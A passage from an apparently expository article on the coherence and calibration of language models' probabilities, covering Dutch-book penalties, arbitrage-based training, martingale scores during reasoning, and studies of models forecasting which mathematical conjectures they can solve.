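| None | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 2.6 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 0.202 |
| Total probability | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.173 |

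Each version reduced contradictions of the kind it targeted. Applying the negation rule lowered the share of failed negation tests from 43% to 9%. But it raised the share of failed conjunction tests from 20% to 65% and doubled the profit from the conditional rule, the measure that had best tracked accuracy across models. The forecasts also became less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues conclude that the gains don't reliably carry over to other rules or to accuracy. The bottom row is an apparent exception, with lower profits on all ten rules and a Brier score that improved by 0.012. But this version asks the model 13 questions per forecast, and averaging many answers often helps by itself. Averaging over rewordings alone improved the Brier score by 0.010. A fair comparison would use the same 13 queries on rewordings of the original question.

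### When coherence must lower the squared error

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens. This appears to imply that making forecasts coherent can't make them less accurate. Pruss (2021) explains in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that the original result requires finitely many possible outcomes and a continuous, strictly proper score that is summed over the claims. Later work dropped the requirement that the score be a sum.

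For squared error, the better forecast is the nearest coherent one, which mathematicians call the projection. Write q for the model's list of credences, q* for its projection and w for the list of truth values (1 or 0) in any possible outcome. Then

|q* − w|² ≤ |q − w|² − |q − q*|²,

where |·|² adds up the squared differences over all the claims. The reason is geometric. The coherent lists form a convex set that contains every possible w. At q*, the line back to q and the line on to w therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, which makes w further from q than from q*.

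For credences of 0.60 in A and 0.55 in not-A, the projection takes 0.075 off each and gives 0.525 and 0.475.

| | Error on A | Error on not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, before | 0.160 | 0.303 | 0.463 |
| A true, after | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.451 |
| A false, before | 0.360 | 0.203 | 0.563 |
| A false, after | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.551 |

The total error falls by 0.011 whether A is true or false. But if A is true, the error on A goes up, because the projection moved that credence away from 1. The theorem's guarantee applies to the whole set of claims, not to each claim. The Brier scores for ArbitrageForecaster apparently cover only the original questions. If GPT-4o mini is worse at negated questions than at plain ones, reconciling the two would improve its answers to the negated questions but worsen its answers to the originals, which would explain the second row of the first table.

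The guaranteed gain is also tiny when the contradictions are small. The average set of forecasts from GPT-OSS-120B could be made coherent by changing each credence by at most 0.002, so the guaranteed gain is at most 0.002², or 0.000004, per claim, compared with the model's Brier score of around 0.2.

The theorem also does not apply to the share of answers on the right side of 50%. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) projected the credences of a small open model without training it. Reconciling claims with their negations raised the share of right answers from 52.7% to 61.2%, but reconciling different wordings lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.55 in one wording and 0.15 in another. The projection gives both 0.35, which lowers the total squared error from 0.925 to 0.845 but turns one right answer into a wrong one.

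### Why the logical relations must be right

The proof holds only if the actual outcome is among those the rules allow. For a random 30-digit number not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, a sensible reasoner gives about 5.4% to "it is prime" and 70% to "it has a prime factor below 1,000". The other 24.6% covers composite numbers whose prime factors are all larger. A checker that omitted these numbers would treat the two claims as negations of each other and raise both credences by 12.3 points so that they sum to 100%. The expected total squared error would then rise from 0.261 to 0.291. Similarly, if a language model writes a "negation" with a slightly different deadline from the original question, the answer to both may be no, and the correction can make the forecasts less accurate.

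Missing a logical relation is safer than enforcing one that doesn't hold. Dragonevskiy points out that the inequality still holds if we project onto any larger convex set that contains all the possible outcomes. So a checker that enforces only the negation rule can't increase the total error, though it will miss some improvements.

In mathematics, the only coherent credence is 1 for a provable claim and 0 for a refutable one, so projecting onto the coherent set would require working out which claims are provable and which are refutable. A limited reasoner can instead project onto the larger set of credences that satisfy the relations it has found so far, and the guarantee still holds.

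Projection leaves coherent credences unchanged, even if they are uninformative. A model that gives 50% to both "N is prime" and "N is not prime" for every random 30-digit number N passes the negation test with a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gives 2% and 97% fails a strict version of the test because its credences add up to 99%, but it has a much better Brier score of about 0.014.

### A penalty derived from de Finetti's theorem

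Prompts can reduce contradictions with less computation than repeated queries, but it is hard to predict which prompts will do so. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar told it how often recent returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when they instead instructed it to count those frequencies and start from them.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to train models for coherence directly. A theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti says that a finite set of credences is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. Andrews uses the size of the best Dutch book as a penalty:

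L(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(wᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the model's credence in event i, bᵢ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on it (negative for a sale), and wᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. Andrews and Sarkar later used this linear program for measurement. A developer could generate sets of related events, ask the model for its credence in each event, and add a multiple of L(p) to the training loss without knowing which events happened. Andrews also suggests having a second model look for sets that expose contradictions, and describing each event in several ways so that the penalty applies when the model's credence changes with the wording.

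Because de Finetti's condition is necessary and sufficient, the penalty covers every contradiction in the set. But Andrews stresses that coherence is not enough. For example, a forecaster that is certain every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. The paper also includes no training experiment. Andrews and Sarkar likewise suggest their linear program as a training reward but don't test it.

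Training for accuracy may reduce contradictions without any such penalty. In a 2025 experiment cited by Andrews, Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and it then did better on the tests of Paleka and colleagues. So coherence and accuracy may be correlated partly because making a model more accurate also makes it more coherent.

### Training against a bounded trader

Dragonevskiy has tested a related objective, partly because training on log loss can produce contradictions. Suppose half the writers in a body of text assert A and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 70% of the texts in one style and 30% in another. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give A 70% when asked in the first style and 30% when asked in the second. Both figures are right as predictions of what a writer would say, but a trader can buy a ticket on A at 30 cents, sell one at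 70 cents and keep 40 cents. More data won't help, because log loss includes no comparison of the two answers.

The remedy is to add a term that does compare them. The full objective is to minimise

task loss + λ × (trader's guaranteed profit) + μ(p − t)².

The trader's profit is |p(A) + p(not A) − 1|/2 for a claim and its negation, and |p₁(A) − p₂(A)|/2 for two formats of one question. The last term, which Dragonevskiy calls the anchor, is the squared error on claims whose truth value t the developer knows. The numbers λ and μ set the weights.

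These traders are much weaker than those in logical induction. They bet once, on at most k claims connected by a given rule, and must profit in every outcome the rule allows. A trader in logical induction can use any polynomial-time strategy, learn from earlier prices and wait for proofs. The limits on the weaker traders let a computer check every allowed bet in polynomial time for a fixed k. Checking a whole set of claims for coherence is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

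A trader that only compares claims with their negations earns nothing from a model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5. In logical induction, a trader could make unlimited money from this model by buying 50-cent tickets on theorems that the deductive process had already proved. The bounded traders never check whether claims are true, so the anchor has to push the probabilities toward the truth.

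Dragonevskiy's first two training experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on simple factual claims in Russian and English. The first experiment left out the anchor, and two of its four runs collapsed. The collapsed models' credences no longer tracked the truth. Some had drifted to 0.5, while others had become extreme and consistent with each other. The second experiment added the anchor and used ten runs.

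| Training | Profit from negations (median, cents) | Profit across formats (mean, cents) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 9.7 | 55% |
| Task loss only | 28.2 | 11.6 | 83% |
| Task loss and trader (first experiment) | 0.3 | 4.3 | 79% |
| Task loss and anchor | 11.8 | 13.7 | |
| Task loss, trader and anchor | 0.15 | 4.1 | 85% |

The trader made the model's answers much more consistent with each other, and some of this carried over to claims about transitive relations (if a is taller than b and b than c, then a is taller than c), which the trader had never bet on. That is a better result than ArbitrageForecaster's. But the difference between 83% and 85% accuracy is within the variation between runs. In a repeat on another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82% with the trader and anchor and 78% without them. Those runs also don't separate the trader's effect on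 accuracy from that of the anchor, which trains the model on right answers.

So the version that worked needed labels. The trader uses only the logical relations, but the task loss and the anchor require known truths. These would be easy to supply in mathematics, because a computer can label millions of 30-digit numbers as prime or composite. The trader could then bet on related claims that nobody has settled.

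There are other reasons for caution. Dragonevskiy had planned to abandon the project if the untrained models' median profits were below 5 cents. They were 2.4 cents or less, but the experiments went ahead because a later analysis found larger contradictions between formats and between claims and their negations. The work has had no outside peer review, and only the project's own records show that its criteria predate the results. One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at the original settings, though four more with adjusted weights did not. Before training, this larger model already seemed almost free of contradictions on the main measure, but it was also nearly certain of most of its answers, including those about invented people and objects.

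## How probabilities change while a model reasons

Suppose we ask a language model whether a 30-digit number is prime and let it reason without search or any other tool. Its credence might start at 4% and fall to 0 a few hundred words later because it has found a factor. This change is logical learning, since the model has only worked out more of what followed from information it already had. Its chain of thought came entirely from the question, the model's weights and some random choices between tokens, and the number's digits already determined its factors.

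Much the same holds for an election forecast if the model can't look anything up. It may recall an old poll halfway through its reasoning and revise its forecast, but the poll was already stored in its weights. The information in the weights determines what probability the model should give each candidate, even though it doesn't determine who will win. A logically omniscient reasoner would assign those probabilities from the start and keep them, while a limited reasoner should revise its probabilities as it reasons, within the limits set by coherence.

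### The martingale property

Let b be a reasoner's credence in a claim A. The reasoner is about to do some thinking that could turn out in several ways, e₁ to eₘ, exactly one of which will happen. For a primality check, these might be "I find a factor" and "I find none". If the reasoner will then adopt the credence it now gives A conditional on the result, its expected later credence is

Σᵢ P(eᵢ) P(A | eᵢ) = Σᵢ P(A and eᵢ) = P(A) = b.

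This is the martingale property. The derivation doesn't assume logical omniscience, because the reasoner only needs to know that one of the results will occur, not which one. Logical inductors have the property in the limit, and the principle of iterated estimation requires heuristic estimators to have it.

Suppose a reasoner assigns claim A a probability of 70% and expects a check to move this to either 90% or 30%. It must consider the rise twice as likely as the fall, since 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. If it thought the rise nine times as likely, its probability after the check would average 84%, so it should raise its probability before checking.

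A model can become more confident as it reasons without its probabilities rising or falling on average. Of the claims that start at 70%, sound reasoning might prove 70% and refute the other 30%, and the average probability would still be 70%.

A model's confidence in its own answer should normally rise as it thinks. Suppose it gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, and a check will move A to 90% or 30% with equal probability. The average for A stays at 60%. But if A drops to 30%, the model will switch to B, which then has 70%. Its confidence in its preferred answer therefore rises from 60% to an average of 80%. A test of the martingale property therefore has to track the probability of one fixed claim, such as "A is correct", rather than the model's confidence in whichever answer it currently prefers.

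### The Martingale Score

The property concerns what a reasoner expects of itself, which nobody can observe directly. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look instead at what happens on average over many questions. They fit a straight line,

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × starting credence + error,

and use the slope β₁ as the score. If claims that start at 0.7 end at 0.72 on average, and claims that start at 0.3 end at 0.28, the slope is 0.04/0.4, or 0.10. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment, because the model moves further in the direction it already leaned.

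The slope also determines what a simple trader can earn. For each claim, the trader buys a number of tickets equal to the starting credence minus the average starting credence (or sells, if the difference is negative), then reverses the trade after the reasoning. The trader's average profit is the slope times the variance of the starting credences. With a slope of 0.037 and a standard deviation of 0.25 in the starting credences, the trader earns about 0.2 cents per claim.

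He et al. prove that a reasoner with the martingale property has an expected slope of zero, but a slope of zero does not guarantee the property. For example, a model that raised every credence by ten percentage points would badly violate the property, yet its slope would be zero because the whole violation would appear in the intercept, β₀.

The experiments covered six models, all from 2025 or earlier, and three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The contested opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. For the third kind, the model had to decide from a paper's abstract and reviews whether a machine-learning conference should accept it. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself, with no system prompt, with a prompt to be critical of its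 prior opinion, and with a prompt to argue only for that opinion. GPT-4o acted as judge and gave a probability before the first step and after every later one.

With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 settings and significantly positive in 48. The table gives the slopes per step without a system prompt.

| Model | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
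| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Over all three prompts, the slopes averaged 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on contested opinions. He and colleagues report an average of 0.086 for paper review, but they seem to have averaged absolute values. With the signs kept, the published slopes average 0.057. All three negative slopes come from paper review with the prompt to argue only for the prior opinion, which should have produced the most entrenchment. The prompt to be critical made little difference overall, since slopes averaged 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no prompt. Debate did better on forecasting, where none of its 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

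A small slope per step can compound into a large change. DeepSeek V3's slope on forecasting was 0.0335 before rounding, so each step multiplies the distance between two credences by 1.0335 on average. If this continued for ten steps, credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would go from 0.40 apart to about 0.56 apart (0.40 × 1.0335¹⁰), for instance to 0.78 and 0.22. The same calculation with a slope of 0.103 gives a distance of 1.07, which is impossible because two credences can't differ by more than 1, so a slope that steep can't persist for ten steps from the same starting credences.

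Such drift reduces accuracy less than its size suggests. If 70% of the claims that start at 0.7 are true, moving them all to 0.78 raises their expected Brier score (lower is better) only from 0.210 to 0.216. But He and colleagues found that forecasts were worse in settings with larger slopes. When the slope was near zero, the Brier score was slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. When the slope was 0.04, the score was slightly above 0.25. They could not show the same relation for paper review, and weak forecasting may partly cause the drift rather than result from it.

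### Other ways to get a positive slope

Noise is the obvious suspect, but it works in the other direction. If the judge records a starting credence of 0.75 where 0.70 would be right, the starting credence looks too high and the change that follows looks too low. Suppose the true starting credences have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the judge's errors one of 0.05. A reasoner with no drift at all would then get a slope of −0.0025/0.0425, or about −0.06. So independent errors can't explain the positive slopes and may hide larger ones. (The effect shrinks if the judge makes the same error at every step of a trace.)

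An underconfident first answer is a better explanation. Suppose a model first assigns 60% to claims of which 70% are true, and 40% to claims of which 30% are true. If its reasoning is then perfectly sound, its average credences will move to 70% and 30%. The average changes are +0.1 and −0.1 for starting credences 0.2 apart, so the slope of change against starting credence is 1 over the whole trace, which is very large. The model violates the martingale property, and a trader could profit from this, but the error is in the first answer and the later reasoning corrects it. Entrenchment would instead introduce an error during the reasoning.

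Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing the outcomes. The upward drift is a mistake if 60% of the claims that start at 60% are true, and an improvement if 70% are. He and colleagues had outcomes for the forecasting questions, and they report that credences tended to move slightly closer to the truth. But they measured this by absolute distance, and drift alone would have the same effect. In the example above, if a model moves every credence from 0.7 to 0.78 without learning anything, the average distance from the truth falls from 0.42 to 0.39, even though the Brier score gets worse.

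The choice of judge is a more serious problem. GPT-4o was prompted to give its own probability, as an independent observer, before the first step and after each one. For five of the six models, the changes therefore measure how far another model's argument moved GPT-4o's credence, so the score depends on both the reasoning and the judge.

The judge also apparently received all the steps at once and filled in every probability in one reply, so it could see the conclusion when it gave the starting credence. Suppose a reasoner starts at 0.50 on every question and ends at 0.80 or 0.20 equally often, and nobody could predict which from the start. If the ending slightly influences the judge, so that it records the start as 0.53 when the reasoner ends at 0.80 and 0.47 when it ends at 0.20, the recorded start predicts the direction of every change. The judge was instructed to use only the current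 and earlier steps, but we don't know how well it complied. Two human raters and three other models gave probabilities that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. This suggests they all read the traces similarly, but raters who saw the whole trace could share the same bias.

A cleaner design would interrupt the reasoning model itself and ask for its credence before it writes any more. It would also include mathematics, which was not one of the three domains tested. We might expect less entrenchment in mathematics, because a model can always find another argument for an opinion, but has nothing left to argue about once it has found a factor by division. The published slopes give this some support, since they are lower on forecasting than on contested opinions for every model and prompt.

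### Answering one question a hundred times

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property without a judge. They told a model to write a long list of answers to one multiple-choice question, drawing each answer at random from its own probabilities. At each position in the list, they read the token probability of every option. The model's earlier answers contain no outside information, so each option's probability should be the same on average at every position.

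On a commonsense question, the average probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, assigned shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently drawn answers into the prompt beforehand removed most of the shift. Further training that pulled the early probabilities towards the later ones also reduced the shift.

Levelling off is a weak test, though, because a model that drew one answer at random and copied it forever would satisfy the martingale property exactly. The settled probabilities were also no better. On commonsense questions, the answers Llama favoured over a whole list were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% for a single direct answer. With both the extra training and the five answers in the prompt, accuracy returned to 77% and the Brier score was slightly better than for direct answers. Kim and colleagues accept that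 reducing drift doesn't ensure calibration.

Their main experiments involve no reasoning between answers. In a smaller trial, they had a 32-billion-parameter model write a series of worked solutions to each of 50 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 50 from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They turned each solution into a vector representing its content and compared the average vector at one position with the average five positions later. The similarity was low at first and then rose, much like the pattern for single-letter answers. But a model that switched to a different method would also produce different vectors, even if its credence in the answer stayed the same, so the trial does not measure the model's credences in mathematical answers.

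### Does longer reasoning improve calibration?

A credence can change unpredictably and still be badly wrong, so we also need studies that compare credences with correct answers, though the main results of these studies conflict.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same families. The models answered questions on trivia, mathematics and other academic subjects, and rated their confidence in each answer by choosing one of ten bands. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration. The exact count is uncertain because two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures on every set of questions, perhaps through a copying error. On one set of difficult mathematics questions, R1-Distill-Qwen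 had a Brier score of 0.218, compared with 0.295 for its ordinary counterpart (lower is better).

They also interrupted traces after each tenth of their length and made the model give an answer and a confidence. They used trivia questions because a model's accuracy on them hardly depends on how long it reasons. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily along the trace, while the ordinary models' calibration showed no consistent trend or got worse. On one set of questions, R1-Distill-Qwen's expected calibration error fell from 0.150 with no reasoning to 0.042 after its full chain of thought, and its AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.782. Its accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 72.7%.

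For example, in one trace the model's answer was Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer, throughout. Its confidence rose when it recalled that he had created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

Such detours seem to matter a great deal to calibration. Yoon and colleagues had another model edit the traces to remove alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the lines that supported the final answer. The calibration error rose to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning at all. The one-sided argument apparently made the model overconfident, much as He and colleagues' account of entrenchment would predict. But when Yoon and colleagues made the models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve.

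*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose users can limit its reasoning tokens. The model read statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and guessed whether the IPCC had expressed low, medium, high or very high confidence in each. It was right 41.7% of the time with no reasoning, 45.0% at its best with a limit of 64 to 192 tokens, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% again with the maximum of 24,576. Its guesses were also too high on average, and this bias grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a limit of 384 tokens.

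The test used 300 statements, so the drop from 41.7% to 35.7% equals 18 statements, or about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two runs as independent. On a second task, classifying how strong the evidence is that various substances cause cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% once the model did any reasoning.

But Lacombe and colleagues measured how well the model guessed a label that other people had chosen, not how confident it was in its own answers. The model can't deduce from a statement about sea ice whether a panel of scientists wrote "medium" or "high" after it. When the model could search the web, its accuracy rose to 88.3%. It had lacked information, so these results are weak evidence about logical uncertainty.

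Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model can commit to a wrong hypothesis early and then grow more confident as it writes in support of that hypothesis. They gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B with four different prompts. They report expected calibration errors of 0.044 when the prompt asked for an immediate answer, 0.104 with two or three sentences of reasoning, 0.050 with a step-by-step solution, and 0.015 with the longest reasoning, for which the prompt asked for several approaches and checking.

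These figures can't be right if they describe the same replies as the paper's other results. Calibration error ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy in each band, so it can't be smaller than the gap between overall confidence and overall accuracy. The paper gives that gap as 0.493 with no reasoning and 0.245 with the longest reasoning. These gaps imply that the model's average confidence rose from about 95% to 98%, while its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. On these numbers, the longest reasoning halved the overconfidence, which is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The evidence is weak either way, because only 42% of replies in the study were usable, and those may have come disproportionately from confident cases.

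| Study | What the confidence was about | How the reasoning varied | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, reasoning models | Own answers to trivia | Researchers interrupted finished traces | Better calibration |
| Yoon and colleagues, reasoning models | Own answers | Researchers forced extra reasoning | No reliable gain |
| Lacombe and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Confidence labels chosen by experts | Token limit | Small gain, then a loss, then back to the start |
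| Hiremath and Hiremath, Llama-3.1-8B | Own answers to trick questions | Prompts for shorter or longer solutions | Less overconfidence, but unreliable calibration figures |

The studies disagree mostly because they measured different things. Reasoning helped when the model could reach relevant information by thinking, such as a half-remembered fact about Athens, and it helped models that had learned to raise and reject alternatives. It helped little when the answer could only come from a document. Trace length also has to be interpreted differently when the model chooses it. A reasoning model usually stops when it has finished its reasoning, so interrupting it removes useful steps, while forcing it to continue may add only repetition.

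The evidence for mathematics comes from comparing different models' finished answers. Yoon and colleagues interrupted models only on trivia questions, so their results don't show how a model's confidence changes during a calculation, where a chain of thought supplies the serial computation that a single forward pass lacks.

### When beliefs settle

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) followed a model's credences sentence by sentence. A reasoning model with 14 billion parameters played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting always scores higher in that round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The opponent followed one of five fixed strategies. The prompt showed the model up to ten previous rounds, so it had all its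 evidence before it began to reason.

After each sentence, the researchers interrupted the trace, asked the model which strategy the opponent was using, and read the token probabilities of the five options. The table shows the median point in the trace after which these probabilities stayed at their final values, and how often the model identified the right strategy.

| Opponent's strategy | Credence settled at | Right before reasoning | Right after reasoning |
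|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% of the trace | 90.6% | 96.0% |
| Always cooperate | 40% | 1.7% | 87.8% |
| Choose at random | 67% | 0% | 26.1% |
| Cooperate until the model defects, then always defect | 82% | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Copy the model's last move | 88% | 49.3% | 51.4% |

Credences settled early when the record of past rounds was easy to read and late when it was ambiguous, which is sensible. The decision to cooperate or defect settled only 98% of the way through the trace, so most of the text preceded the decision rather than justifying it afterward. Some of the low scores may not be errors, because a model that has not yet defected cannot distinguish an opponent that always cooperates from one that cooperates only until the model defects.

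Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that the model rarely recovers once it has committed to a wrong belief. The settling points can't support this, because they are found by looking back from the final credence, so a settled credence is by definition one that doesn't change afterwards. Another of their results suggests that the model's credence moves too much. In 94.6% of the rounds against the copying strategy that ended with the wrong identification, the model had favoured the right one at some earlier point.

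The martingale property limits such reversals. A reasoner with 90% credence in a claim must expect its later credence to average 90%. If it has a chance x of falling to 10%, its expected later credence is at most 0.1x + (1 − x), so x can be at most 1/9. The chance of climbing back from 10% to 90% is also at most 1/9.

In one round against the copying strategy, the model's credence in the right answer rose close to 1 three times and collapsed towards 0 each time, making five reversals after the first rise. If each reversal spanned at least the range from 10% to 90%, a coherent reasoner would give this sequence a probability of at most (1/9)⁵, or about 1 in 59,000. Tirapongprasert and colleagues picked this round as an illustration, but they had only 7,500 to pick from, so a coherent reasoner would be unlikely to produce even one like it. Such swings tend to make the Martingale Score negative,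 because a high credence then predicts a fall. This is the opposite of entrenchment. The swings may also come partly from how credence was measured, since token probabilities can jump between extremes when the model would state a more moderate number.

The same kind of interruption would work equally well with primes. A tester could give a model random 30-digit numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, stop its reasoning at fixed points and ask for the probability that the number is prime. The average credence should be about 3.6% at the start and at every stop. The Martingale Score also needs starting credences that vary, so the tester could add 10-digit numbers with the same endings, for which the sensible starting credence is about 11%. Because number theory gives the right starting credences, the tester could also distinguish an overly cautious first answer from drift during the reasoning.

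## Probabilities on open conjectures

Number theory gives a sensible credence that a random 30-digit number is prime, and a computer can then check whether it is. For an open conjecture, there is no comparable way to derive a credence or check the answer. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that certain zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, all lie on one vertical line. No theorem gives the probability that it is true.

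A language model will give a probability for an open conjecture if asked, but people often confuse whether the conjecture is true, whether anyone will settle it by a given date, and whether this model can settle it now. A mathematician might reasonably give a 95% chance that the conjecture is true, a 30% chance that someone will settle it by that date, and almost no chance that she can settle it now. Only the first question is purely about logical uncertainty. The second also depends on who works on the problem, and the model's own success depends on how much computation it can use and on random token sampling.

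News that a conjecture has been settled can change the probability that it is true. P versus NP is the problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, Hemaspaandra and William Gasarch published a poll in which Gasarch asked people who believed P≠NP to imagine hearing that someone had settled the problem, but not which way. About 20% of the 89 who answered said they would then guess P=NP. This can be rational. Someone with 95% credence in P≠NP should switch if a proof would be more than 19 times as likely to turn up now in the case where P=NP as in the case where P≠NP. That could be so, because a single algorithm could prove P=NP, while nobody seems close to proving that no such algorithm exists.

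### One hundred problems in geometric analysis

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether a model can predict which conjectures it can settle. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study shapes. On August 12, 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures, 50 obscure and 50 moderately well known. It was supposed to have at least a 50% chance of proving or refuting each one, and it gave a probability for each.

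Models of the same family then worked on all 100 until September 1. They could search the web, run computations and use parallel copies to do research and review results. The researchers also had every claimed solution written in Lean.

Thirteen of the 100 problems didn't count because eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts and five had no clear statement that matched what the original authors meant. Of the other 87, the model solved 9, people solved 3, and 75 stayed open. The model's forecasts for these 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but its success rate was 10.3%.

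| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Always forecasting the actual success rate of 10.3% would have scored about 0.09, though nobody knew that rate in advance.

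The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714, but it improves the Brier score only slightly. Over the five bands, miscalibration adds about 0.27 to the score and resolution subtracts only about 0.01. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its band would still give a score of about 0.083, barely better than the constant forecast.

Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a plausible reduction as a proof. It estimated a 90% chance of solving one problem about minimal surfaces, but only reduced the problem to inequalities it couldn't prove. It estimated 85% for another, but got only as far as two conditions on the signs of explicit quantities.

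In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave GPT models up to three attempts at each of 200 conjectures sampled from recent mathematics papers. The typical unresolved attempt contained five to eight statements with proofs and also seemed close to a solution. But attempts with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution on the next try.

### How far to trust the forecasts

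GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose its own problems, but this is a weak excuse for any miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster that discards every problem it rates below 50% should still be calibrated on the rest.

The request for 100 problems may have done more harm. If the model could find only 20 problems it was likely to solve, it might have filled the rest of the list with harder ones and raised its estimates for them to the required 50%. Nearly half of the 87 forecasts were below 60%. Padding doesn't easily explain the eight forecasts between 80% and 89%, though, which implied between six and seven successes and produced three. The model might also have been quite accurate about problems it would have rated below 50%, but we have no forecasts for those.

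One argument settled two of the problems and another settled three, so the nine successes came from about six separate arguments. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled the problems in related groups, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance, so there is only weak evidence that the model could rank its problems. The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger, because no plausible grouping would close the gap between 62% and 10%.

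In Khaitan and colleagues' study, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above, compared with 5 of the other 70. They suggest that working only on the highest-rated problems would save computing time. But if the ratings were meaningless and the problems independent, the top 17 would still include at least 4 of the 9 successes about 7% of the time. The model may also have worked longer on the problems it rated highly, which would have made its ratings look better than they were. Khaitan and colleagues don't report how much effort went into each problem.

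A 60% chance of success has no clear meaning unless the budget is fixed. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) had models try to settle 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. The share they settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Khaitan and colleagues describe the forecasts as covering "one or two focused sessions", but the model's original list was based on a period of several weeks.

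The count of nine may also be slightly too high. For some of the harder proofs, the Lean files assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet contain, and the study doesn't fully rule out that some of the results were already known. But correcting for either problem would increase the measured overconfidence.

The ranking was also weak on randomly sampled conjectures, which avoid the problem of self-selection. A smaller GPT model had scored each conjecture in Jenne and colleagues' dataset for how viable a near-term solution looked. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures with claimed proofs from the solving models and 0.26 for those left unresolved, and the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. No experts checked the proofs, and a viability score isn't quite a forecast that a particular model will succeed.

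### Claude and the zeta function

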